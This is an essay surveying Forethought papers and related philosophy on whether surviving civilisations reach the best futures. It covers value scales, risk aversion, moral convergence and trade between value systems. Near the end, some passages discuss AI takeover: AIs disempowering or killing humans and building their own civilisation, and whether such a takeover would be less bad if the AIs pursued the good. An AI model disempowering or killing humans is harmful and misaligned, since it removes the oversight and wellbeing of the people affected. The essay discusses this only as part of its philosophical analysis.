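Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that only a narrow range of futures achieve most of the value that is feasible. They place futures on a scale from 0 (extinction) to 1 (the best feasible future) by comparing them with gambles. A future is worth 0.3 if getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. They call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly-great".

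Moorhouse and MacAskill's main test case is "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals suffer very little. Most of us would intuitively call this future mostly-great, because we wouldn't give it up for a coin toss between something even better and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that intuition appealing but reject it. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that the gain in value from today's world to common-sense utopia may be very small compared with the gain from there to the best futures.

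One argument for this is that for thousands of years most people lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and even the victims often didn't see these practices as wrong. Many moral views condemn today's societies just as strongly. Opponents of factory farming point to the tens of billions of animals that live in misery each year, and opponents of abortion point to the more than 70 million abortions a year. These views may not all be right, but if any of them is, a society can lose much of its value through a flaw that most of its members don't mind.

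This doesn't show that a rich future society would have such flaws. Cheap meat grown without animals could end factory farming even if nobody's moral views changed. Forethought acknowledges that material and intellectual progress might remove today's flaws by default.

Other questions would become more important with wealth and technology. A society that can design new minds has to decide what makes a life go well. If only conscious experience matters, it might do best to fill space with simple minds in constant bliss. If friendship, knowledge and achievement matter too, that future would miss almost everything of value. The society must also decide whether people may own digital beings and whether those beings may vote. Denying them rights may wrong most of the population. But if they can vote, they may soon outnumber humans and take control, which would be a disaster if human values are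 especially important. Some environmentalists would even object to settling space, because they would rather leave it as a nature reserve.

The same mistake can ruin a small future or a large one. To show how much value one mistake might destroy, Forethought models a future's value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. If a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, the average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. Similarly, someone with good health, work and friendships may still have a low quality of life because of severe depression.

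If a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average future is worth 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures are even half as good as that.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the factors always rise and fall together, because wiser societies do better on all of them, the average rises to about 0.17, and about 13 per cent of futures are at least half as good as the one at the 99.9th percentile. If the factors are independent but never fall below 0.8, the average is about 0.59. So the model gives a narrow target only if a society can do very badly on one factor while doing well on the others. The examples of digital minds and theories of wellbeing make this believable, but they don't establish how likely it is.

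### How much better are the best uses of resources?

Forethought classifies moral views by how common mostly-great futures would be if people tried no harder than they do today to promote the best outcomes. On "fussy" views they would be very rare, and on "easygoing" views they would be common. The simplest fussy views are linear, meaning that twice as many resources, equally well used, produce twice as much value. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible.

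A future that used all the galaxies could still fall far short of the best one if most uses of them were much worse than the best. The Moral Power Laws hypothesis makes a strong claim of this kind: among the things that people like for their own sake and want to create, a few are many orders of magnitude more valuable than the rest, even after weighting each by how strongly people want it. For example, the 86 billion neurons in one human brain could make about 430 rat brains. People are attached to human brains, but it would be lucky if evolution had found the arrangement of matter that produces the most happiness. A classical utilitarian might prefer "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, which hardly anyone wants to make.

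People who think value depends on what we care about can reasonably reply that if we reflected carefully and still had no preference between hedonium and other strange arrangements, none of them would be vastly more valuable for us. The hypothesis is less gloomy than it sounds, because a future could capture a millionth of the possible value and still be far better than anything in history.

*Beyond Existential Risk* examines a more precise claim, Extremity of the Best. It compares the ways surviving civilisations are likely to use resources by their efficiency, the value produced per unit of resources. A use is near-best if it is at least 90 per cent as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. Extremity of the Best is true if the other uses that produce positive value are on average less than a thousandth as efficient as the near-best uses.

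This claim requires good but imperfect uses to be rare as well as much less efficient than the best. Suppose likely uses are spread evenly across 20 orders of magnitude of efficiency, so that a use is as likely to score between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on up to 10<sup>20</sup>. The best uses are then only about 50 times as efficient as the average of the rest, because uses slightly below the best pull the average up. The narrow-target argument requires much less, since a future that uses everything at 40 per cent of the best efficiency already fails to be mostly-great on a linear view.

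Even if almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, it doesn't follow that almost every likely one is, because people choose what to make. Libraries are full of readable books even though almost every possible string of letters is gibberish. Similarly, people who aim at the good make the best uses of matter more likely than they would be in a random sample of arrangements.

Human experience offers some evidence about how far value can vary. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss before his epileptic seizures might be worth ten years of life. If Dostoevsky meant five seconds, and meant it literally, the bliss was about 60 million times as good as ordinary life. Forethought suspects that both men were exaggerating. In a preliminary survey, people compared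 their most intense experience with their second most intense. More than half said the first was at least twice as intense, and many gave much higher ratios. This suggests that a few experiences are far more intense than the rest, but a ratio of two between a person's top two experiences is far smaller than a ratio of a thousand between the best uses of resources and the average.

Research on perception suggests that good futures differ less in value. Under the Weber-Fechner law, each doubling of a stimulus adds the same fixed amount to the strength of the sensation. Our perception of light, sound and weight roughly follows this pattern, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings do too. But *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that differences may be small within one kind of experience and huge between kinds. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby,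 while holding one baby is many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

The paper also offers readers a choice between ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences of their lives and a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. Someone who maximises expected wellbeing should take the gamble only if the best possible experience is more than 1,000 times as good as the best she has known. In another version, three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years, replace the gamble. Three days are about a 1,200th of ten years, so the best possible experience would have to be more than about 1,200 times as good. In both cases, most people would probably choose the ten years that match their best experiences, or at least hesitate.

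These choices show what we value now, but we may be unable to imagine much better experiences. Evolution didn't shape us to be happy. Terrible pain comes much more easily to us than great joy, perhaps because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few minutes but can't gain anything as important in that time. Other kinds of minds might feel joys at least as intense as our worst pains.

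Other theories of wellbeing are even harder to test. If value comes from satisfying preferences, we would have to compare the strength of different beings' desires. To test the view that appreciating beauty is good in itself, we would have to know whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. The paper takes no position on Extremity of the Best, which seems right given how indirect the evidence is.

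### If value has an upper limit

We could instead deny that a future's value grows in proportion to its resources. Suppose the value of a future with N lives is N/(N + 10<sup>17</sup>), which rises with N but never exceeds 1. Harling's Earthbound future of 10<sup>17</sup> lives is then worth 0.5, and the simulated future of 10<sup>45</sup> lives is worth almost exactly 1. The simulated future has 10<sup>28</sup> times as many lives but only about twice the value, which is too small a difference to favour steering in Harling's model unless steering is the easier task.

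The limit has this effect only if it falls within a certain range. If today's world nearly reached it, we would gain little by saving the future. If it were far above 10<sup>45</sup> lives, value would be nearly linear across all of Harling's futures.

It also matters whether the limit applies to the whole universe or only to what humanity adds. Suppose there are already 10<sup>60</sup> alien lives, and N in the formula counts both them and us. The universe is then so close to the limit that anything we add makes only a minute difference. But 10<sup>45</sup> extra lives still add 10<sup>28</sup> times as much value as 10<sup>17</sup> do, because value rises almost in a straight line over such a small change in N. So if the universe is very large, as Forethought thinks likely, a limit on its total value has almost no effect on how we should compare human futures.

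We could avoid this by limiting only the value that humanity adds, but such a view can prefer one option to another that offers a better chance of reaching every level of total value. We must also decide how to combine good and bad things. One approach applies a limit to each separately and then adds the results. Suppose the limits are 1 and −1, and one wonderful star system is worth 0.5 while one terrible system is worth −0.5. If humanity settles 10<sup>22</sup> systems, all of them wonderful except one that is full of suffering, the future is worth at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the one bad system cancels half the value of all the others. Views like this are also fussy, but about eliminating suffering.

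The other approach subtracts the bad from the good and applies the limit to what is left. One terrible system among 10<sup>22</sup> then makes almost no difference, so this view is easygoing. But suppose a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out a larger number of happy galaxies, leaving a future no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the whole future mostly-great. Forethought finds this implausible and concludes that easygoing views are only a narrow range of the possible views. But those views can still deserve a lot of confidence. Someone who feels sure that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can be might accept this odd result to keep that belief.

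A limit on badness is harder to accept than a limit on goodness. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings in excruciating pain. Suppose a gamble would either end civilisation painlessly before this began or make the suffering population ten times as large. If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, we should take the gamble only if the chance of the larger population is below 10 per cent. That seems about right, but few people feel that a utopia ten times as large is ten times as good.

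If goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, positive futures can be very similar in value while terrible ones differ enormously. Steering the future would then have great value, but almost all of it would come from preventing or reducing suffering, and very little from turning a good future into one of the best.

### Risk aversion

So far, only the value of outcomes has changed. Someone could agree that the simulated future is 10<sup>28</sup> times as good as the Earthbound one and still refuse to give a small chance of it that much weight.

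*Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022) applies a theory of this kind, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Suppose a birdwatcher can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, so the risky trip has the higher expected value, at 50 species to 49. Buchak's theory still allows her to prefer the safe trip, by giving more weight to the worse outcomes. If she weights a good outcome by its probability raised to the power 1.5, a 50 per cent chance counts as about 35 per cent, and the risky trip is worth the same to her as a sure sighting of about 35 species.

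Pettigrew considers four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life. He gives a long happy future, worth 10<sup>19</sup>, a one in a million chance; extinction within a century, worth 10<sup>6</sup>, one in a thousand; and a long miserable future, worth −10<sup>19</sup>, one in a billion. The remaining probability goes to a long mediocre future, worth 10<sup>13</sup>. The happy and mediocre futures each contribute about 10<sup>13</sup> to expected value. With the birdwatcher's attitude to risk, a one in a million chance counts as one in a billion, so the happy future contributes only about 10<sup>10</sup>, and nearly all the value that survival has for her comes from the mediocre future.

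Pettigrew supposes that a donation to make a long happy future more likely also raises the chance of a long miserable one, by a third as much, because work to ensure that humanity survives may save a civilisation that turns out badly. Someone who maximises expected value would still donate. But the theory implies that someone slightly more averse to risk than the birdwatcher should instead fund a painless end to humanity, because she gives a small increase in the chance of the worst future about a thousand times as much weight as an equal increase in the chance of the best. Many people will take that as a reason to reject either the theory or its use here, and Pettigrew considers how they might do so.

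The conclusion also relies on figures that Pettigrew admits are speculative. If work to prevent extinction didn't make a miserable future more likely, the birdwatcher would have no reason to prefer extinction. The example does show that risk aversion reduces the importance of the best futures without making survival the safe choice. Because risk-averse people give more weight to bad outcomes and less to good ones, they have more reason to prevent the worst surviving futures than to pursue the best.

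### Very small probabilities and incomparable futures

Forethought notes that, on a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia, because common-sense utopia uses so little of the universe. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for this willingness to gamble on tiny probabilities of enormous value. A low enough limit on value prevents it, and so does ignoring very small probabilities.

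Suppose we ignore any outcome with a probability below one in a million. If survivors have a 1 per cent chance of reaching the best futures, as in Harling's example, the rule doesn't exclude those futures. If the chance is one in a trillion, the best futures drop out of the calculation, however many lives they contain. But we have to apply the rule to preventing extinction as well as to steering. In Pettigrew's model, a donation changes the probability of extinction by less than one in a billion, so if we also ignore small changes in probability, we have to ignore the donation's effect.

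Some futures may be impossible to compare. Forethought considers only views on which, of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good, which it calls a substantial assumption. Someone might think that a galaxy of simulated minds and a galaxy of biological humans are both better than extinction, but that neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. She couldn't put the two futures on one scale from 0 to 1, so F would have no single value for her. She could still see a reason to prevent extinction, or to avoid a third future that is clearly worse than both galaxies, but no reason to steer from one galaxy to the other. The more futures we can't compare, the fewer opportunities we have to steer usefully between them.

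### Combining theories of value

Someone unsure which theory is right might average their verdicts. In an example from Forethought, she gives equal credence to three theories. Value has no limits on the first, limits in both directions on the second, and an upper limit only on the third:

| Future | No limits | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
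| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Her average value for common-sense utopia is about 0.53, because its value is almost zero on the unlimited theory and close to the top of the scale on the other two. Uncertainty tends to undermine Dichotomy in this way, since a future can be near one end of the scale on every theory without being near either end on average.

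The averages assume that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three theories. We could just as well match the theories at a different pair of outcomes. Suppose she must choose between a safe option and an ambitious one. The safe option has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, 5 per cent of the best feasible future and 5 per cent of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future, 20 per cent of extinction and 10 per cent of the worst feasible future. On the scale in the table, the safe option averages 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, because the worst feasible future is so bad on the third theory.

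But twice as much suffering is twice as bad under both the theory without limits and the theory with only an upper limit, so perhaps the worst future should be equally bad under both. To make it so, we multiply every value in the unlimited theory by 10,000. The safe option now averages about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667. The probabilities and her confidence in each theory are unchanged, but the ambitious option has gone from far worse than extinction to ten times as good as the safe one.

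Forethought thinks it is a mistake to compare theories by giving the best feasible future the same value on each. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If we had already fixed the best feasible future at 1, that discovery would have cut the unlimited theory's influence over ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. Another approach gives every theory the same variance, so that none has higher stakes overall. This makes the two options nearly equal, with the safe one slightly ahead. This method and the pairwise one both give the unlimited theory more influence over choices between good futures, which makes the average view fussier. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill mentions a draft estimate that someone uncertain about morality should give suffering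 about 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness.

A defender of Dichotomy could use the same freedom. If we equalise variances, or match theories on some everyday harm such as a stubbed toe, the best outcomes are worth much more if Extremity of the Best is true than if it is false, so that view could dominate the average even if it is probably false. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that more extreme theories would dominate in turn. Suppose one theory makes the best uses of resources a thousand times as good as typical ones, and another makes them a hundred thousand times as good. Unless we are at least a hundred times more confident in the first, the second contributes more to the average. The same is true of a still more extreme theory, and if the sequence never ends, the average has no finite value. We could avoid this if our confidence fell at the right rate as theories became more extreme,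 but exactly that rate is hard to justify, so a method that lets the most extreme theory dominate is weak support for Dichotomy. Even if Extremity of the Best is true, different groups might divide the universe between them. If one group controlled half of it and made the best possible use of its share, the future would be worth at least half of the maximum unless the others caused harm.

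## Would a civilisation that survives reach the best futures anyway?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, explains why the best futures could be rare among possible futures and still be likely. It compares them to aeroplanes, which are common because engineers design them to fly, even though few ways of shaping metal produce something that can. The survivors might reach the best futures through convergence, meaning that they get there without anyone steering them.

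If convergence is strong, survival work comes first, however much good futures differ in value. With MacAskill's figure of 0.8 for S, but an F of 0.9 rather than 0.1, the expected value of the future would be 72 per cent of the best feasible. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 90 per cent, while perfecting the surviving futures would raise it only to 80 per cent. Harling called convergence the most obvious response to the case for steering, but wondered whether it was naively optimistic.

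### The basin of attraction

Bostrom remarks that many sufficiently good civilisations would "asymptote to the optimal track". *Beyond Existential Risk* takes this to mean, for example, that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value will go on to achieve 90 per cent, and compares the idea to a planet's gravity. An object that comes close enough goes into orbit or hits the surface, and any other object escapes. Similarly, a civilisation above some ethical threshold would drift towards the best futures, and one below it would drift towards a future worth almost nothing.

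Improving a civilisation's values could still do good, because it might bring the civilisation above the threshold. But a civilisation that stays below the threshold loses nearly everything it could have had, so improving its values would be a way of reducing existential risk.

On a more extreme view, nearly all surviving civilisations end up as the same kind of society, which may not be a good one. Suppose cultural evolution pushes every survivor towards a society worth 5 per cent as much as the best feasible future. By MacAskill's measure, Flourishing would be a much larger problem than Survival, but survival work would still come first because survival would be the only thing we could change.

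*Beyond Existential Risk* objects that an immortal dictator might take control of the world. Evolutionary pressure wouldn't constrain him, so the future would depend on what he wanted. All survivors would reach the best futures only if such a dictator would discover what is good and then do it. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of its essay believed he would. But he might learn what is good and not care. If moral beliefs motivate by themselves, he might avoid moral arguments to keep his preferences.

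The threshold version can count the rule of a cruel or indifferent dictator as an existential catastrophe. It is harder to account for a dictator with fairly good values, who might hold civilisation at 30 per cent of its potential forever because he prefers it that way.

### Would great wealth go to moral ends?

There is an economic argument that even dictators would eventually turn to the good. It assumes that people have quasilinear utility, which has the form

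U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is what a person spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral ends. The function f flattens out, because a tenth house adds less to her life than the first one did. The function g keeps rising in roughly a straight line, because the thousandth person she helps matters as much as the first.

For example, suppose U = ln(x) + y/1,000,000, with both amounts in pounds. Another pound spent on herself adds about 1/x, and another pound spent on moral ends always adds a millionth. She therefore spends her first million on herself and everything else on moral ends. She gives nothing if she has £100,000, and 99.9999 per cent if she has £1 trillion. If she cared a thousand times less about morality, she would spend her first billion on herself and still give away 99.9 per cent of the trillion. Forethought expects that advanced technology could make future decision-makers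 millions or even billions of times richer than we are. Even people with a weak preference for the good might then devote most of the universe's resources to it.

The argument gives good reason to think most resources will go to wants that are hard to satisfy, but those wants may be selfish. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to collect as many galaxies as possible. Rivalry could have the same effect. A person who wants to be richer than everyone else needs no more money once she is the richest, but if many people want this, their combined demand for wealth has no limit.

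Today's billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. Forethought estimates that they give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or 6 per cent of that income. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because people who would give away everything beyond their first trillion dollars would look just as selfish today.

People could also spend their wealth on mistaken ideals, such as endless temples to a favoured god. Forethought distinguishes wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, from wanting a particular thing one believes is best. If Alice helps the poor only because she cares about the poor, she won't stop when she learns that something else would do more good. Forethought suspects that most people are like Alice and many would find the idea of reflecting on what is best confusing or pointless.

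Altruists might instead gain a larger share of wealth by being patient. People who care about future generations tend to save more, so their fortunes should grow faster. But if altruists start with 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 1 per cent a year relative to everyone else's, they will own less than 3 per cent after a century and half after about 460 years. That will be too late if people make the most important decisions within the first century and can't reverse them. Selfish people and fanatics can also save, so patience doesn't guarantee good values either.

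People might even prevent their own moral improvement. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which decision-makers know that moral arguments would persuade them to use their resources for the good. Because they don't want to do so now, they might bind themselves to their present plans or arrange never to hear the arguments.

### Would people come to agree about what is good?

People with very different moral views already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, perhaps because these are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure matters, and someone who thinks wellbeing consists in getting what you want will both favour curing diseases. But if technology lets them design whole lives, the hedonist might aim for uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the other would consider nearly worthless.

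Forethought adds that humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so people whose moral views are close now may still diverge as they reflect more. In the same way, two people who start from the same spot and each walk 10 metres will still be close together whichever directions they choose, but if they walk 100 miles, they may end up very far apart.

The spread of democracy and the decline of slavery suggest that reflection leads people towards better values. But this trend also shaped our own values, so we would probably approve of it wherever it had led. Some of the trend may also have depended on conditions that won't last. Oppressed groups often won their rights by protesting and going on strike, which animals such as chickens can't do. Future people might create digital servants that never complain, so a lack of protest wouldn't show whether the servants were being wronged.

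Advanced AI could help by correcting factual mistakes and errors of reasoning, which cause much of today's moral disagreement. Forethought expects AI to become better at ethics than any human, but doubts that this will be enough to reach the best futures. People may choose AI advisers as politicians choose human ones, to help them carry out their existing views. They may also refuse advice they don't like. For example, most people buying their partner a birthday present would still buy it even if they suspected that, after years of reflection, they would decide to give the money to strangers.

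Someone who expects more convergence could reply that people who want whatever is best have a reason to learn from each other. Some theorems about rational disagreement suggest that if these people are unsure which moral theory is right and share all their evidence, the probabilities they give each theory will converge. They would then favour similar futures, even if the theory they found most likely was false.

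But the standard theorems require everyone to start with the same probabilities before seeing any evidence, and people with different moral intuitions may not. Sharing evidence also wouldn't settle a dispute between someone who simply wants to help chickens and someone who simply wants to help cows. The reply is most convincing for a society of open-minded people who care about getting ethics right, though even they might all agree on the wrong theory. It is much less convincing for a world divided between ideologies.

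### What realism and antirealism imply

Moral realism is the view that there are facts about value that are true whatever anyone thinks. According to one quick argument, we can be optimistic whether or not realism is true. If there are such facts, people will eventually discover and act on them. If there aren't, strange things that nobody wants, such as hedonium, have no special value, and we lose nothing by failing to create them.

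The realist half of the argument depends on how people would discover moral facts. Non-naturalists think these facts are independent of both the physical world and our desires. On the usual version, moral facts don't cause anything, so they can't influence what a civilisation believes, and we are lucky if our moral beliefs are true. Naturalists think moral properties are part of the natural world and that we detect them, perhaps through empathy or introspection. We could then expect some convergence among beings with the right senses, but our descendants might lack those senses.

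Kantian constructivists, whom some philosophers count as realists, think that anyone who reasons in a certain way must, by their own standards, accept certain moral conclusions. Beings who reason that way would therefore converge. Humans may reason that way, but an AI built to predict text might not. On all three views, whether a civilisation converges depends on what its members are like.

Even people who discover the moral truth may not act on it. Forethought expects that, if moral realism is correct, the truth would strike most people as very weird. Some philosophers think that you can't sincerely believe an act is wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. If so, people may avoid learning inconvenient moral truths. Otherwise, they could learn the truth and ignore it, as many of us do when we accept that we should give more to charity but don't.

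Antirealists deny that there are objective facts about value. Many think that what is good for you to promote depends on what you would want after ideal reflection. Convergence would then require different people's reflection to lead to the same conclusions, and Forethought sees little reason to expect that. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what size and type of brain produces it most efficiently. They may also disagree about how to reflect, for example about how far to trust an intuition that conflicts with a simple theory.

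But antirealism may also make agreement less necessary. If reflection would leave you indifferent between hedonium and other strange uses of matter, more futures would count as best by your standards, so it would be easier to reach one of them. Antirealism leads to pessimism only for people whose reflective preferences are both precise and unusual.

Forethought finds both almost no convergence and convergence among humans, aliens and AIs more plausible than convergence among humans alone, which many people expect. If the best futures are a very narrow target, what humans have in common isn't specific enough to lead them all there. Something outside human nature would have to, such as strong arguments for the correct view, and those arguments might persuade aliens and AIs too.

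Convergence that broad would weaken the case for survival work as well as for steering. If aliens would also reach the best futures, they would make good use of the resources we left behind. An AI takeover would also be less bad if the AIs went on to pursue the good. So convergence most strongly supports survival work if only humans converge, which is the possibility Forethought finds least plausible.

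### Compromise between different values

People might reach the best futures without agreeing on what they are. Forethought compares this to a millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he can acquire most of the coins because he wants them much more than their owners do. A small group that cares about distant galaxies might acquire most of them in the same way.

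Suppose people with common-sense values hold 99 per cent of the power, and total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, hold 1 per cent. The majority wants a common-sense utopia throughout the Milky Way and has no use for the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach. Each group rates outcomes on a scale where its own ideal future is worth 1. If the two groups divide every galaxy in proportion to their power, the majority gets 99 per cent of the Milky Way and rates the result at 0.99. The utilitarians get 1 per cent of every galaxy and rate the result at about 0.01, if the majority's share adds almost nothing to total happiness.

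Now suppose the majority takes the whole Milky Way, and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies. The majority values this future at 1, and the utilitarians value it at 1 minus one 20-billionth. Both groups gain, although the utilitarians gain far more. The majority might therefore demand more, but the utilitarians could give up a million galaxies and still value the future at 0.99995.

In a comment on Harling's post, Daniel_Eth pointed to a similar proposal by Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman to fill 99.99 per cent of the universe with hedonium and leave the rest to humans or their descendants. If the universe means the galaxies within reach, the remaining 0.01 per cent is about 2 million galaxies.

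Groups can also trade because they want different kinds of star systems or differ in how much they mind delay and risk. Forethought thinks advanced AI could make such trades easier by finding good bargains and making contracts impossible to break.

### When trade fails

The two-group example works because the majority's wants are easy to satisfy. If both groups instead had linear values and each wanted every galaxy for a different use, a group would lose as much value by giving up one galaxy as it gained by receiving another, so neither would benefit from a swap. The future would still be worth 0.99 to the majority and 0.01 to the minority.

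They could still gain by finding a use of resources that they both value. If one group cares only about bliss and the other only about wisdom, a society of blissful, wise beings might be 80 per cent as good as the best use of resources by either standard. If the groups have equal power, both should accept this shared society, because an even split would give each only 50 per cent of what it wants. But if the group that values bliss has 99 per cent of the power, it will accept sharing on at most 5 per cent of the resources. The minority then gets 4 per cent of what it wants, which is still very little, though more than the 1 per cent it would get from dividing the resources by power.

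Forethought expects such shared uses to be rare among linear views, because each view probably has a very specific best use of resources. Similar values can even make trade harder. If two groups each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god, the same temple can't satisfy both, but either group might reach a bargain with an environmentalist.

If the correct view is linear, it therefore matters how many other people have linear values. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand holds the correct view, about one in a hundred people with linear values will hold it. But the proportion could be lower, because people's linear wants remain once they are rich enough to satisfy their other wants. Quasilinear utility therefore makes the timing of a bargain important. Many people today might give up a claim on distant galaxies in return for a comfortable life, but once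 everyone is comfortable, they may want the galaxies too.

Threats could do more damage than a failure to trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, he has less to spend on good things, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Suppose suffering counts for 100 times as much as an equal amount of happiness. A future that devotes 99 per cent of its resources to happiness and 1 per cent to carrying out threats is then worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction.

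Forethought considers whether compromise would produce a mostly-great future according to several kinds of moral view. The middle column of the table covers the case where people use a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats.

| If the correct view has | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| An upper limit, applied after subtracting bad from good, with bads not weighing heavily | Likely | Likely |
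| The same limit, with bads weighing heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| An upper limit, applied to good and bad separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No upper limit, with bads not weighing heavily | Unlikely unless other groups value compatible things | Unlikely unless other groups value compatible things |
| No upper limit, with bads weighing heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely unless other groups value compatible things |

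Trade also requires enough people to have power. If one person in a million would come to hold the correct view, a world where billions of people share power will include thousands who do, but a ruling group of ten will probably include none. Even in a democracy, the majority might ban something that it mildly dislikes but a minority values enormously. Some majorities might also refuse to trade because they care about what happens in every galaxy. A religious group that regarded hedonium as an abomination wouldn't sell distant galaxies to people who planned to fill them with it, even if it had no use for them.

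These arguments have led MacAskill to raise his estimate of F. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put the expected value of the future, if we survive, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Some of the arguments about convergence and compromise persuaded him to raise this to nearly 10 per cent, and after examining them further he settled on 5 to 10 per cent.

An average like this may combine two very different possibilities. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that survivors converge or compromise well, giving an F of 0.9, and a 90 per cent chance that they don't, giving an F of 0.01. The average F is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099, and 91 per cent of it comes from the optimistic possibility. Someone with these beliefs would therefore work on survival mainly because survivors might converge or compromise well.

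### Divided futures

Compromise can produce futures that are good but much worse than the best. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses this as an argument against Dichotomy. If value is linear and only one group makes the best use of its resources, the value of the future rises smoothly with that group's share of the universe. Individuals may also divide their resources between moral and selfish ends, which makes more intermediate outcomes possible.

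The argument applies even if there is a wide basin of attraction, as long as some groups remain outside it. It also doesn't require any group to suffer a catastrophe. Slightly increasing the share of resources held by people with better values wouldn't drastically change humanity's potential, so it wouldn't normally count as reducing existential risk.

But a very fine division could support Dichotomy. Suppose each of ten equal groups has an independent 10 per cent chance of making the best use of its share. The chance that none does is about 35 per cent, that exactly one does about 39 per cent, and that two or more do about 26 per cent, so the value of the future varies widely. With a million groups, the proportion that succeed will almost certainly be within 0.2 percentage points of 10 per cent. Nearly every surviving future will then have about the same value, and changing what one group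 does will make almost no difference.

This defence of Dichotomy assumes that the groups are independent. Settlers who all come from Earth may inherit the same laws, technology and moral ideas. If a change made before they left raised each group's chance of success from 10 to 11 per cent, the value of the whole future would rise from about 10 to about 11 per cent of the maximum, however many groups there were. So dividing the future among many groups supports Dichotomy only if nobody can influence what the settlers have in common.

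## Can anyone now change which good future comes about?

If the settlers of space inherit their laws and values from Earth, a change made here could affect every society they establish. Harling thought this would be "much harder" than improving our chance of survival, but didn't argue the point. The post only listed some ways to try, such as persuading people to value simulated minds or helping to create a single world power that would pursue the best future. For any of these to work, the change would have to last, and we would have to know that it was for the better.

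### Do all effects wash out?

The effects of most good deeds seem to fade. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, one reader pointed out that GiveWell, which compares charities by cost-effectiveness, leaves the far future out of its calculations. According to the wash-out objection, the effects of any attempt to steer the future will fade too, because values drift, empires fall and people rewrite their constitutions. Extinction, however, is permanent. On this view, even if survivors would achieve only a tenth of what they could, we should work on Survival because we can't predictably improve on that.

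MacAskill replies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the objection supports much less than its defenders think. If nobody can predict how good different civilisations will be, we can influence only whether there is a civilisation at all. Even if humans went extinct, another species or aliens could replace us. If each has a 50% chance of doing so, our part of the universe stays empty in only a quarter of the cases where humans die out. If we also expect the replacements to do as well as we would, we should think that preventing human extinction does only a quarter of the good it seemed to.

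The objection gives even less support to preventing an AI takeover. AIs that disempowered or killed us would probably build a growing civilisation of their own. We have a long-term reason to stop them only if we can predict that their civilisation would be worse than ours. The same applies to a permanent dictatorship. Under Maxipok, we should prevent both, so a longtermist who thinks everything except extinction washes out should reject Maxipok and try only to keep some civilisation in existence.

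A defender of Maxipok could reply that human futures resemble one another far more than they resemble a future run by AIs. MacAskill answers that human futures also vary enormously in value. This shows that a great deal is at stake, but the defender may still have a point, because we have better grounds for thinking that an AI with arbitrary goals would waste the universe than for ranking a future led by the United States against one led by China (MacAskill's own comparison). Still, anyone who argues this way accepts that some effects on the quality of civilisation are predictable, and must judge the others case by case.

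### How long an effect might last

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney models washing out as a constant chance each year that some unrelated event cancels the effect of what we did. If that chance is 1 per cent, the effect lasts 100 years on average. For it to last a billion years on average, the chance would have to be one in a billion. The model also covers survival work, since a later catastrophe could undo its effect.

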